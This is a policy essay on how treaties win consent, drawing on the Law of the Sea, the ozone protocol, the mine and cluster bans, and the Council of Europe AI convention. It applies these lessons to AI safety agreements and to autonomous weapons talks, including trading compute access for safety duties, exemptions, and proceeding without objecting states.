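In March 1983, Reagan announced that the United States would follow the convention's rules on navigation and other traditional uses of the sea, and would recognise other countries' rights in their coastal waters if they respected American rights. He also claimed a 200-mile zone for the United States. His government treated these rules as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty. Many developing countries protested that states could not pick and choose from a package. But the ban on reservations applied only to parties, so it could not stop a non-party from using the straits. The United States got most of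 what it wanted from the deal without making its share of the concessions.

When the convention entered into force in November 1994, almost all the states that had ratified it were developing countries. The industrial states had just obtained an agreement that changed how the seabed authority votes and removed the compulsory sale of technology, the production limits and the duty to finance the enterprise. Germany, France, Japan, Britain and Russia joined the convention between 1994 and 1997. The United States signed the new agreement, but the Senate never approved it.

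The package won nearly universal acceptance for rules on coastal waters and navigation that might have failed separately. But the benefits promised to the poorer countries depended on an industry that had barely begun, while the naval powers could use the straits at once. When metal prices stayed low and governments turned towards free markets, the industrial states could renegotiate those benefits, but the poorer countries could hardly take back access to the straits. A government offered future computing power in return for immediate duties should worry that the offer could also be renegotiated after it has taken on those duties.

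### The ozone fund and trade limits

The ozone treaties dealt better with states that wanted the benefits without joining. Under the 1987 Montreal Protocol, industrial countries promised to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying chemicals then common in refrigerators and spray cans. Developing countries that used little of them could delay the cuts for ten years. This temporary exemption did not satisfy China or India, which expected to build many more refrigerators and stayed out.

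In London in 1990, the parties added a fund to pay the extra costs that developing countries would face in replacing the chemicals. It had $160 million for its first three years and would get another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The parties paid for consent and tightened the rule at the same meeting, as the example with C suggests they could. The earlier rule was to halve CFCs, and the new one was to end their use in industrial countries by 2000.

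The parties also gave other countries an economic reason to join. From 1990 they banned imports of the controlled chemicals from countries that had not joined, and they later banned exports to them. A non-party could avoid these bans by showing that it obeyed the limits anyway. By 2009 every member of the UN had ratified the protocol.

The money and the trade limits came so close together that nobody can say exactly how much each contributed. China and India had demanded help with the costs, so the fund probably mattered a great deal to them. A smaller country that relied on imported chemicals may have cared more about the trade limits. Both measures also cost less because chemical companies were finding substitutes. The fund could calculate the extra cost of converting a factory, but nobody could calculate what giving up a lead in AI would cost a country.

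The trade limits depended on the protocol being able to enter into force without every state's consent, which a consensus forum does not allow. It needed ratification by only 11 states with two thirds of the world's consumption, so a reluctant government had to compare joining with being left outside. Suppose C would lose 2 points from a trade ban and 1 point from joining the treaty. C would then rather join. But if C can veto the whole treaty, it can block the text, avoid the ban and lose nothing.

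### Access to AI in return for safety duties

In the UN's 2026 consultations, governments put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. This suggests that a trade of this kind may be possible in AI. If some governments want computing power more than they dislike safety duties, others could offer them computing power in return for accepting those duties.

There is little evidence for such a trade, however. The consultations recorded people's priorities, not what they would give up for them. Participants included governments, civil society, business, universities and the technical community, according to IT-Online, and the groups other than governments have no national computing budget to offer. A trade needs a government that wants other countries to accept safety duties and can offer something in return. The United States has by far the most computing power, but its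 government rejects global rules.

Research on older treaties gives the idea some support. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) note in *Governing dual-use technologies* that the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that states do not build nuclear weapons, also helps its members with peaceful nuclear energy. The organisation that enforces the ban on chemical weapons helps with peaceful chemistry. They suggest that an AI agreement could attract members by sharing safe applications of the technology. The nuclear and chemical organisations both have very wide membership, though that alone does not show that the help persuaded states to join.

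Computing power is a good candidate for payment because a supplier can withhold it. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) quotes a description of it as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable". Access to the straits was hard to withhold, so the United States could use them without joining the convention. The benefits of safety are also hard to withhold, since a country that signs nothing still gains if others prevent a disaster.

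What the recipients would promise in return depends on the threshold at which the rules begin to apply. Scholefield and colleagues review treaty proposals that would regulate any model trained with more than a set amount of computation. The thresholds range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, so the highest is 10,000 times the lowest. A country with no model above the threshold could sign without changing anything it does, so anyone who paid for its signature would get little for the money at first.

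Paying early may still be worthwhile, because a government can accept reporting duties more easily before it has a powerful AI industry to protect. Recipients could develop such an industry, since the fund would help them train larger models and companies might move there to escape stricter rules at home.

Some of the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review go further and would allow the most powerful models only in a joint international laboratory. Governments could offer a share in the laboratory's work to states that gave up their own projects. This would offer states much more in return for a much stricter rule, and those with the best national projects would have the least reason to accept.

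No AI forum appears to have traded access for binding safety duties. The American and Chinese resolutions of 2024 resembled the two halves of such a deal, but the UN General Assembly adopted them separately and neither was binding, so no government had to accept one to get the other.

The closest arrangements outside the UN concern supply and trade. Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on chips, AI and rare minerals, had 24 signatories by the summer of 2026, according to Tanner and colleagues. Its founding declaration is not binding. At its June summit, the United States and 34 other countries endorsed a "pro-growth" approach to AI. The State Department was offering grants of $1 million to $50 million for work on shipping and customs, starting with a pilot in Panama. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish China's World AI Cooperation Organization, which Chinese officials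 describe as a platform for cooperation on innovation. The United States and China are evidently willing to offer their partners benefits, but neither seems to be asking them to take on safety duties in return.

The autonomous weapons talks offer even less room for a trade. The In den Bosch package on the human role combined only paragraphs about these weapons. Russia might want relief from sanctions, but the CCW cannot give it, and Western governments would be unlikely to trade it for a rule on human control.

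### Taking the benefits back

A state that is paid to sign an agreement may still not comply with it. If B receives its whole fund on the first day, it has its 6 points and can save 3 by not reporting. Instalments remove most of that temptation. Suppose the package runs for six years, with costs and benefits spread evenly. Each year B gets one point from the fund and loses half a point on reporting, while A gains five sixths of a point from the reports and gives up a third of a point. Both gain half a point a year overall, and either would lose that gain if it ended the deal.

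Some benefits suit instalments better than others. A supplier can cut off cloud computing quickly and see roughly how much a customer uses. Chips stay with the recipient once delivered, though they lose value as better ones appear. The weights of a trained model are the worst choice, because the recipient can copy them and nobody can be sure of getting every copy back.

A country that receives chips for its hospitals could use them to build cyber weapons. India did something similar in 1974, when it tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Remote access to finished applications carries less risk of this kind, but it's also worth less to a government that wants its own AI industry.

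Recipients want access that nobody can take away. Tanner and colleagues report that Guterres called for "locked-in" access for developing countries at the Geneva meeting in July 2026. They also cite a commentary on an American embargo on the newest models from the US company Anthropic, so recipients had reason to fear losing access.

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran shows that the side that offers an incentive can be the one to break the agreement. Iran limited its nuclear programme and accepted inspections, and other states lifted economic sanctions in return. The United States withdrew in 2018 and reimposed its sanctions. According to Wasil and colleagues, Iran kept to the limits at first, then complied less and less as the sanctions tightened. The Trump administration had complained, among other things, that the deal did not cover Iran's missiles or its role in regional conflicts. Leaving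 those subjects out probably made agreement easier, but it also gave a later American government reasons to withdraw.

A sensible AI deal would specify when a supplier may suspend access, and let someone other than the supplier judge whether a recipient has broken its promises. It would also need the main suppliers to apply the same terms. If the United States made access to computing power conditional on safety duties and China did not, a government that disliked the duties could turn to China, which would give the United States a strong reason to relax its conditions.

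## The case for opt-outs and side pledges

If paying a state to accept a duty costs too much, the other states can excuse it from that duty instead. Everyone then agrees to one main text, which binds some states more than others.

A government that objects to part of a treaty can still join with a reservation, which declares that it rejects a particular provision or accepts only part of it. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties permits reservations unless the treaty bars them or they would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. An interpretive declaration is milder in principle because it only states how the government reads a provision, but it can be hard to distinguish from a reservation. In September 2026, Türkiye declared that "must" in the report on autonomous weapons only reflected duties states already had. If a government read a treaty that way, the treaty would require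 very little of it.

States can also put extra duties into an optional protocol, a separate treaty attached to the main one, and let each government decide whether to join. Or the main text can offer a choice between two ways of meeting a duty. Some governments or companies can also make a separate pledge that adds to the main text's requirements, unlike a reservation, which reduces them.

### What an exemption can save

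Suppose five states are negotiating a treaty on advanced AI that contains ten duties. State A accepts nine of them but refuses to let inspectors into its laboratories. If the others delete inspections from the treaty, each of the five states has nine duties, for a total of 45. If they keep inspections and let A opt out of them through a reservation, A has nine duties and the other four still have all ten, including inspections, for a total of 49.

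The offer also helps the others find out what A really objects to. A government that blocks a whole treaty can keep its reasons vague, but to ask for an exemption it has to name the duty it can't accept. If it keeps blocking after the others have exempted it, it probably objects to the rule binding other countries too.

But the total of 49 counts every state equally, which can be badly misleading. If A's companies train eight of every ten advanced models, inspections in the other four countries will cover only two of the ten. Those four may also change their minds, since a state like B might accept inspections only as long as its competitors face them too. If all five states end up with the exemption, the total falls back to 45 and the inspection duty in the treaty applies to no one.

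An exemption that brought Russia into an agreement on autonomous weapons could make France less willing to accept the agreement. According to Entrevue's *Military AI*, France wants international rules but also wants to avoid constraints that its main strategic competitors would not apply.

### The CCW's choice of protocols

The CCW has let states choose which of its rules to accept since 1980. The convention is mostly a framework, and the limits on weapons are in its protocols. A state joins by accepting any two protocols. It could accept the bans on blinding lasers and on weapons whose fragments X-rays can't detect, and leave out the rules on mines and incendiary weapons.

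The United States used this freedom when it joined in 1995 with only the protocols on undetectable fragments and on mines. It accepted the protocol on incendiary weapons in 2009, with a reservation. That protocol bans air attacks with incendiary weapons on military targets located among civilians, and the United States kept the right to make such attacks if it judged that they would do less harm than other weapons. Several European governments objected to the reservation.

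Supporters of flexible treaties can point out that the United States was a party to the CCW for those 14 years and eventually accepted more of its rules. But its reservation applies where the protocol protects civilians most, and it leaves the judgement to the attacking government.

A protocol on autonomous weapons would likewise bind only the states that accepted it, so Russia could let the others adopt one and then stay out. Yet Russia led the resistance in November 2026, according to Head Topics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*. The right to stay out was evidently not enough, perhaps because Russia feared that a protocol would stigmatise its weapons or create pressure to join later. An opt-out helps when a government objects to being bound itself, but does little when the government doesn't want the rule to exist.

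### France's mix of binding and non-binding parts

At the November conference, France sought support for another kind of flexibility, which Head Topics calls a hybrid approach. It would combine legally binding provisions with non-binding measures rather than excuse particular states. Its report, written before the conference ended, does not list what each part would have included.

The 2026 idea divides duties into two tiers by legal force. France's 2024 submission to the United Nations also proposed two tiers, but they separated weapons that states should prohibit from weapons they should only regulate.

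A mixed instrument might suit the United States, which is reluctant to accept new legal obligations but was willing to keep working for five years. It would offer less to a government that opposed negotiating at all. An anonymous diplomat quoted by Head Topics said only one delegation was actively opposing a process focused on negotiations.

The value of the French idea depends on which rules are binding and which are only recommendations. The binding part could ban weapons that no commander can control, while the recommendations covered training and record-keeping, which would be a real gain. But the easiest version to agree on would put existing law into the binding part and everything new into the recommendations, so states would take on no new legal obligations. The new mandate leaves the legal form open until 2028, so France can still pursue the idea.

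### The Council of Europe's convention on AI

The fullest example of built-in flexibility in an AI agreement is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the European Union, adopted the convention on 17 May 2024 and opened it for signature in Vilnius that September (Council of Europe, 2024). The convention covers AI systems that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

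Eleven states from outside the Council of Europe took part in the negotiations, including the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and Mexico. Russia, which the Council had expelled in 2022, did not take part, and neither did China. None of the 11 was a party to the European Convention on Human Rights, and some had no general law on AI companies.

The negotiators dealt with this partly through drafting. The treaty's explanatory report, also from the Council of Europe (2024), explains that parties must "adopt or maintain" measures, so a country whose laws are already good enough need not pass new ones. No provision is meant to create new human rights, and each party applies its existing obligations to the use of AI. The drafters took their definition of an AI system from the OECD's November 2023 wording, which several of the outsiders had already accepted as OECD members.

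The harder question was how to treat private companies. Under Article 3, every party must apply the convention to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, a party can either apply the convention's principles and obligations or take "other appropriate measures" against the risks. It must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and it can change the declaration at any time. According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report, voluntary measures can be enough.

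In *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, Stoyanova attributes the treaty's scope, including its treatment of companies, to the setting in which states negotiated it. The treatment of companies probably mattered most to the United States, which had no federal law comparable to the EU's AI Act.

Critics objected to the exemptions during the talks. In September 2023 the Council's conference of non-governmental organisations stressed that every member state has to ratify the European Convention on Human Rights, and recalled that the Council's cooperation with other countries was supposed to rest on that convention too (CINGO, *Limitations Related To National Security In CoE Framework Convention on AI*, 2023). On this view, outsiders should meet the European standard. The Council's Parliamentary Assembly welcomed the finished draft but regretted that it "does not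 cover to an equal extent public and private actors" (CAIDP, *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*), and the final text kept this difference.

### What a state owes if it uses every exemption

The convention allows only one reservation, which lets a federal government limit its duties where its constitution leaves a matter to its states or provinces. The other exemptions are in the text itself, so a government can use them without making a reservation.

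| Activity | What a party may leave out | What it still owes |
|---|---|---|
| Public bodies and companies acting for them | Nothing, apart from the exclusions below | Risk assessment, remedies and independent oversight |
| Other companies | The detailed duties | Some measures against the risks, which may be voluntary, and a declaration of its choice |
| National security | The whole convention | Respect for existing international law and for its own democratic institutions |
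| National defence | The whole convention | Nothing under the convention, though other international law applies |
| Research on systems not yet in use | Almost everything, unless tests could interfere with rights or democracy | Some exchange of information about risks |
| State or provincial governments in a federation | Duties that the constitution leaves to them | The central government must inform them and encourage them to act |

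A government that uses all of these still has obligations. Suppose its welfare office uses AI to decide who receives benefits. The office must assess the system's risks and keep records. Where the country's international obligations require a remedy, people who are turned down must be able to get enough information to contest the decision, and to complain to an authority. The government must also give an independent body the powers and money it needs for oversight. Within two years of joining, it must report to the other parties, including on what it has done about private companies. Ordinary policing also remains covered.

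The convention would do much less about a company that trains a dangerous model. During development, the exclusion for research would usually apply. After the company released the model, the government could rely on a voluntary promise to test it. If the army bought the model, the army's use of it would fall outside the convention, which excludes defence. Under the convention, each party should consider whether certain uses need a ban, but each party decides for itself, and no international court reviews the decision.

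So the convention requires some change from countries with weak controls on their own officials, but very little from countries that don't want to change how they treat their AI companies. Its drafters expected governments to extend their treatment of companies as their approaches to regulation developed, but set no deadline.

### Signatures without ratifications

The exemptions attracted signatures. In October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories, including Britain, the EU and five of the 11 outside states: the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and Uruguay. No EU member has signed separately, but the EU's ratification covers its members' territory as far as the EU's powers allow.

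The EU ratified the convention on 15 May 2026, and no other signatory has. The convention won't bind anyone as a treaty until it enters into force, about three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. The EU isn't a member, so the convention needs four more ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members.

Only three signatories have declared what they will do about companies. Norway will apply the convention's obligations to them, while Ukraine will take other measures. The European Commission (2025) proposed that the EU apply the obligations through its AI Act and other laws, and the EU made that declaration when it ratified. The EU is the only signatory to have ratified, and it did not need the exemption for companies because it had already regulated them.

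Two years is not long for a treaty that national parliaments have to approve, so it is too early to call the concessions a failure. They may also have achieved less than it seems. Keeping the United States in would matter mainly because most of the leading AI companies are there, but the convention would let the country rely on voluntary measures for those companies. The Europeans would get regular reports on what the United States did, which might embarrass it if it had done nothing.

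The exemptions would be hard to remove later. An amendment takes effect only after every party accepts it, so a party that relies on an exemption can veto its repeal. Under the preamble, further instruments may supplement the convention, so parties that want stricter duties can negotiate one among themselves, but it would bind only the parties that joined it.

### The testing arrangement and the company commitments

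The arrangements beside the AI summits work in the opposite direction, because the main declaration stays general and a smaller group promises more. An early example is Britain's statement at Bletchley Park on testing. The governments in the group were Britain, the United States, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Australia, along with the EU. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral and xAI.

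Under the arrangement, companies would remain responsible for making their models safe, but they would no longer be the only ones to check that they were safe. Governments and companies would test the next generation of models together, and governments would build their own testing capacity and work towards common standards. The statement did not oblige a company to hand over a model or to delay a release if a test went badly.

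The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which Britain and South Korea announced in Seoul in May 2024, went further. The first sixteen companies to join each promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit and to define thresholds at which a model's severe risks would become intolerable without adequate safeguards. Each also promised to explain what it would do if a model reached a threshold, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. The companies would be open about all this, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal too much commercially sensitive information.

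The ministers in Seoul set no thresholds of their own. The companies could be more specific, partly because they controlled the models and could promise to test them without waiting for a parliament. A company that disliked the terms could also stay away without stopping the others, and the companies did not have to agree on a number because each would set its own thresholds. This makes the commitments less strict than they sound, since a company can set a high threshold or raise it when a model comes close.

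Side pledges can include companies whose governments stay out. Zhipu AI, a Chinese company, made the Seoul commitments, although China did not join the ministers' statement. Side pledges also let the host secure specific commitments from some participants without losing others' support for a broader text. Britain might have lost China's support for the Bletchley Declaration if it had included its testing plans there. It kept that support by putting the plans in a second document.

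Governments may treat a side pledge as a substitute for a rule. The New Delhi declaration took note of voluntary schemes and required almost nothing. A company can also abandon a promise more easily than a government can leave a treaty, and checking whether companies have kept their promises requires separate evidence. Still, a pledge removes nothing from the main text, so its supporters have less to justify than a government that asks for an exemption.

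### A test for exemptions

The inspection example shows why an exemption should be narrow. A's reservation removes one duty in ten, and the others can see which one. An exemption for "national security" is much wider, because the government using it has a large say in what counts. The Council of Europe's convention covers systems with both civilian and security uses when they serve non-security purposes, but outsiders may not be able to tell which purpose a system serves.

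An exemption should also be public, since B can't decide whether to accept inspections without knowing who has avoided them. The convention requires declarations for exemptions covering companies but not for the national security exclusion, so a government can rely on that exclusion without telling anyone.

A time limit on an exemption can shift the burden of getting consent onto the exempted country. If the exemption lasts three years and only consensus can renew it, that country needs the others' consent to keep it, whereas they would need its consent to end a permanent one. The ozone treaty set a time limit when it let developing countries delay their cuts by ten years.

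Finally, the exemption should not be available to the states whose conduct the rule is meant to change. If A trains most of the advanced models, exempting A from inspections defeats their purpose, even if the reservation is narrowly worded.

| Exemption | Narrow? | Public? | Time-limited? | Closed to the states that matter most? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of CCW protocols | No; a state can leave out all but two | Yes | No | No |
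| Council of Europe: private companies | No; most companies | Yes, by declaration | No | No |
| Council of Europe: national security | No | No declaration needed | No | No |
| Ozone treaty: delayed cuts | Yes; only developing countries that used little | Yes | Yes, ten years | Yes, at first; industrial countries could not use it |

The states that matter most are often the ones refusing consent, so a strict reading of the last condition would rule out opt-outs where negotiators most want them. A narrow exemption that expires may still be worth granting to such a state if the alternative is no treaty. If the state refuses even that, it probably never intends to accept the duty.

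Negotiators in Geneva could apply the same test to autonomous weapons. French officials want more automation for intercepting enemy drones, according to Entrevue. An exemption for systems that attack only incoming drones would leave a ban on targeting people intact, and the parties could review the exemption after a few years. But an exemption for any use that a government considers necessary for national security would cover nearly every weapon the negotiators are trying to regulate.

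## The case for going ahead without the states that object

An exemption keeps a reluctant state in a treaty but gives it fewer duties than the other members. The other states can instead write the rule they want and leave the objector out.

The argument for going ahead starts from the principle that a treaty binds only the states that join it. A ban among a hundred governments would leave Russia legally free to build the banned weapons. But when Russia withholds consent in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), it stops the hundred from using the convention to bind themselves. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint statement with two other groups, Verity Coyle spoke of states "weaponizing" the consensus rule. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) argues that if some states won't join,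 "those that still value international law must undertake it nevertheless".

Supporters also expect a strict rule to change what outsiders do. It may make a weapon so disreputable that allies and companies avoid it. Members may deny outsiders trade or technology, and governments that first refused the treaty may join if it works. If supporters are right, a state that objects loses something when the others go ahead.

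### From a blocked conference to a vote

In 2009 the United States agreed to support UN talks on a treaty regulating arms exports, provided that the conference decided by consensus. The first conference failed in July 2012, when the United States, Russia and others asked for more time. At the second, on 28 March 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria objected to the final text. Mexico proposed adopting it anyway, arguing that the UN had no fixed definition of consensus. A similar argument had prevailed at the climate conference in Cancún. With three states openly objecting and Russia, a major power, insisting on the consensus rule, the conference's president, Peter Woolcott of Australia, did not overrule the objectors.

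Kenya and other states then took the text to the UN General Assembly. On 2 April, five days after the conference failed, the Assembly adopted the Arms Trade Treaty by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. The same three states voted no, while Russia, China and India abstained. The treaty entered into force in December 2014 and now has more than 110 parties.

The three objectors could gain little by holding out. When the Assembly convened the second conference, it asked for a report as soon as the talks ended, so everyone knew the text could go to a vote.

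However, the Assembly voted on a text that diplomats had written under the consensus rule, with concessions to keep the large exporters' support. For example, states must control ammunition exports but need not report on them, as the United States had wanted. The vote bypassed the vetoes of three states but left such concessions in place. The United States voted for the treaty and signed it but never ratified it, and in 2019 it announced that it would not join. China joined in 2020. Joining has not settled how strictly states apply the treaty either. Britain, a party, kept supplying arms to Saudi Arabia during the war in Yemen, which campaigners said broke the treaty.

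### Four years of votes on autonomous weapons

Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons turned to the UN General Assembly because it decides by majority, as the Arms Control Association, an American research group, explains. Austria introduced the first resolution in 2023, and states have voted on one every year since. A draft goes first to the First Committee, which deals with disarmament and includes every UN member, and then to the full Assembly. The table gives the votes for and against, and the abstentions.

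| Year | First Committee | Full Assembly | What the text asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164–5–8 (1 November) | 152–4–11 (22 December) | A report by the Secretary-General on governments' views |
| 2024 | 161–3–13 (5 November) | 166–3–15 (2 December) | Informal talks in New York in 2025 |
| 2025 | 156–5–8 (6 November) | 164–6–7 (1 December) | Completion of the CCW group's elements, "with a view to future negotiations" |
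| 2026 | 163–5–9 (29 October) | Not yet held when the Geneva conference ended | Negotiations on an instrument |

In the committee votes, which are the ones to compare across all four years, support fell slowly from 164 to 156 while the texts proposed little. It then rose to 163 when the text called for negotiations, so the stronger proposal evidently did not drive supporters away.

The leading military powers did not follow. The United Nations recorded Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia as voting against the resolution in committee in 2023. SGI, a Buddhist organisation that tracked the resolution, reported the smaller vote in the Assembly that December. The Arms Control Association's *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions* lists both 2024 votes. Human Rights Watch (2025) names only Belarus, North Korea and Russia as opponents that year, and India has not voted no since 2023.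 The United States and Israel also voted no in December 2025, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). The Times of Israel's *UN to debate rules for ‘killer robots’* reports that both did so again in October 2026.

China abstained in 2025 and 2026. In Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*, Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations says that China favours a binding instrument "when conditions have matured". She considers this ambiguity deliberate.

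Until 2026 the sponsors asked for less than they could have won. Stop Killer Robots, in *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), called that year's resolution "modest" and regretted that it did not mandate another round of talks in New York. Officials from 96 countries had attended the round in May 2025. The resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), encourages states to "conduct further exchanges" but does not say where. Austria and its co-sponsors wanted to support the expert group in Geneva, and a stronger text might have looked like an attempt to replace it. The United States had told the First Committee that it did not support a parallel process, according to CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons*.

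A government can also vote for talks in New York without deciding whether it will sign the result. By Human Rights Watch's count, 76 states had said by September 2026 that they supported moving to negotiations, less than half the 163 that voted for negotiations in October. Some of the difference comes from states that never made a statement either way.

The limits of a majority are clearest when most of the states voting don't have the weapon in question. On the same day in December 2025, the Assembly demanded that humans keep control over nuclear command systems that use AI. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. Six of the nine states with nuclear weapons voted against it: France, Britain, the United States, Russia, Israel and North Korea.

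### The mine ban and the cluster munitions convention

Governments that wanted to ban anti-personnel mines negotiated outside the Assembly. In October 1996, five months after the CCW adopted its amended protocol on mines, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa before the end of 1997 to sign a total ban. He invited the states that wanted a ban, so the others could not weaken the text from inside. Negotiators met in Oslo in September 1997, under rules that allowed a two-thirds vote. The United States asked for an exception for Korea and a delay before the main duties applied. The other governments refused, and the United States withdrew. In December, 122 governments signed the treaty.

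The Mine Ban Treaty later grew to more than 160 parties, which have destroyed over 55 million stockpiled mines. It required many members to change what they would otherwise have done. Finland, for example, joined in 2012 and destroyed about a million mines that its army had planned to use.

Norway used the same method for cluster munitions, opening separate talks in February 2007, three months after the CCW had declined to negotiate. In Dublin in May 2008, 107 states adopted a convention that bans nearly all such weapons, and about 110 are now parties. The United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan and Israel have joined neither treaty.

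### What the bans did to outsiders

The two bans changed the behaviour of some states that never joined. Legal trade in anti-personnel mines almost stopped, and the number of countries producing them fell from more than 50 to about a dozen. The United States used almost no anti-personnel mines after the 1991 Gulf War. It kept making cluster munitions for longer, but in 2016 it suspended their sale to Saudi Arabia. That year Textron, the last American manufacturer, also announced it would stop making them. By then many banks and pension funds in member states refused to invest in companies that made cluster munitions.

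It is hard to say how much of this the treaties caused. The United States had suspended exports of anti-personnel mines in 1992, five years before the ban, so opinion there was already changing. Expensive guided weapons had also made both kinds of munition less useful to rich armies. Textron's decision is better evidence of stigma, because the company had many civilian customers and gave up a legal product that its government still wanted to be able to buy.

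The stigma against mines and cluster munitions was weakest where they seemed most useful. Russia has laid mines across much of occupied Ukraine since 2022. The United States began sending Ukraine cluster munitions in July 2023 and approved anti-personnel mines for it in November 2024.

The war then led some members to leave the treaties. Lithuania left the cluster munitions convention in March 2025, the first state to do so. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the mine ban in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. Ukraine announced that it was suspending the mine ban, although the treaty does not provide for suspension or allow withdrawal during a war.

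All five states that left the mine ban border Russia, which never joined it. They joined when a Russian attack seemed unlikely and left once that changed. Most members stayed, and in December 2025, 159 states voted for a General Assembly resolution supporting the treaty, 19 abstained, and only Russia voted against it. But a country in Africa or Latin America gives up little by staying, because it has no border with Russia to defend. A ban on autonomous weapons would have the same weakness, and it might show sooner, since the states closest to Russia would be the first to face its drones. Poland already abstained on the autonomous weapons resolution in 2025.

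Going ahead without the states that object can also prevent a later, weaker agreement that would include them. In 2011 the United States, with support from other major producers, proposed a CCW protocol that would have banned cluster munitions made before 1980. About 50 states, most of them supporters of the 2008 convention, refused it because it would have given newer cluster munitions some legal approval. They may have been right that a weak protocol would have damaged the stronger ban. But without the protocol, the states with the largest stocks remained free to keep the older weapons, which were the least reliable.

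### Routes out of the CCW after November 2026

The November 2026 mandate gives the expert group until 2028 to develop an instrument but does not guarantee a treaty. Infocom, a Greek news site, reports that some observers and former military officers want states to be ready to consider a process outside the CCW. The Red Cross, quoted by Anews, urged governments to "find a way" to deliver what the 163 had called for. Governments could try to do so in at least three ways.

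One route uses the CCW itself. Under Article 8, any party can propose a new protocol in writing, and if a majority agrees, the UN Secretary-General convenes a conference open to all states. Stop Killer Robots puts the majority at 65 parties. By September 2026, 70 had expressed support for negotiations, so there may already be enough votes.

Article 8 makes it easier to convene a conference than to adopt a protocol at one, though. Under Article 8, protocols "shall be adopted in the same manner as this Convention", and the 1980 conference adopted the convention by consensus. Russia could attend and claim a veto there too. The conference would also have to agree on its rules of procedure before it began, and Russia could obstruct that. According to Infocom, diplomats said that Russia's procedural objections led to the cancellation of some formal sessions in November.

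The General Assembly could convene a conference that decides by vote, as it did for nuclear weapons. That conference adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in 2017 by 122 votes to 1, but as of October 2025 none of the treaty's 74 parties was a nuclear-armed state. The treaty is the strongest counterexample to the hope that a ban will shame a weapon's main holders, though nuclear weapons matter more to their owners than any drone does. This route will also lose a prominent supporter, since AP notes that Guterres leaves office at the end of 2026.

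Or a few governments could invite others to negotiate, as Canada and Norway did. The seven countries that proposed negotiations before the November conference are obvious candidates. Excélsior reports that in early September Brazil, for 47 states, and Algeria, for the African states, called for binding rules, and that in October 50 countries, including France, called human control over the use of force urgent. France, Germany and Britain all joined the mine ban without the United States, but they would have to decide again whether to go ahead without it, this time on a weapon they are now developing themselves.

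A separate treaty could be stricter than anything the CCW is likely to adopt. Stop Killer Robots wants it to ban autonomous weapons that target people, which the expert group has not addressed. The campaign says one year of talks would be enough and that starting matters more than the choice of forum. But the new mandate makes starting harder, because governments that prefer to wait can now say they are waiting for 2028.

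### Smaller groups on AI

The REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain) summits began in The Hague in February 2023. No state has a veto at them, and their texts are not binding. About 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the first text, which called for the responsible use of military AI. At the second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, about 60 countries endorsed a more practical "blueprint", including the United States but not China. The third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, produced a text that affirmed human responsibility for AI weapons and encouraged risk assessments, testing and clear chains of command. Only 35 of the 85 governments present endorsed it, and both the United States and China refused.

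Britain, France, Germany and Ukraine were among the 35. Ruben Brekelmans, then the Dutch defence minister, called the situation a prisoner's dilemma, in which governments want responsible limits but don't want to limit themselves more than their adversaries do. REAIM grew more specific and lost first China, then the United States and many smaller countries. The change of government in Washington may explain the American refusal better than the wording does. Either way, the countries that stayed did not win back any of the leading powers.

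In 2024, Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United States and the EU formed a network of national AI safety institutes without China. The institutes are government bodies that test advanced models, and their experts run tests together and compare methods. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety".

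This group includes the United States, the country that matters most. Tanner and colleagues report that the American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 to test their models before release, and already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. But the network has no rule that a model must pass a test. An American executive order of June 2026 sets up a voluntary scheme for developers to give the government up to 30 days of access before release, and it expressly rules out compulsory licences. The network therefore covers the leading companies without requiring anything of them, unlike the mine ban, which imposed strict obligations but did not cover the largest armies.

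China is building its own group. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and Xi Jinping promoted it at that year's Asia-Pacific summit, where the United States skipped the leaders' meetings. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai in July 2026, and the organisation will probably be based there. Representatives of more than 70 states and international organisations expressed support for it at a briefing China held at the UN on 31 July, according to 24 Chasa (2026), a Bulgarian newspaper relaying Chinese state media. More than 40 of them apparently praised the organisation without signing the agreement, though some were not states and could not sign.

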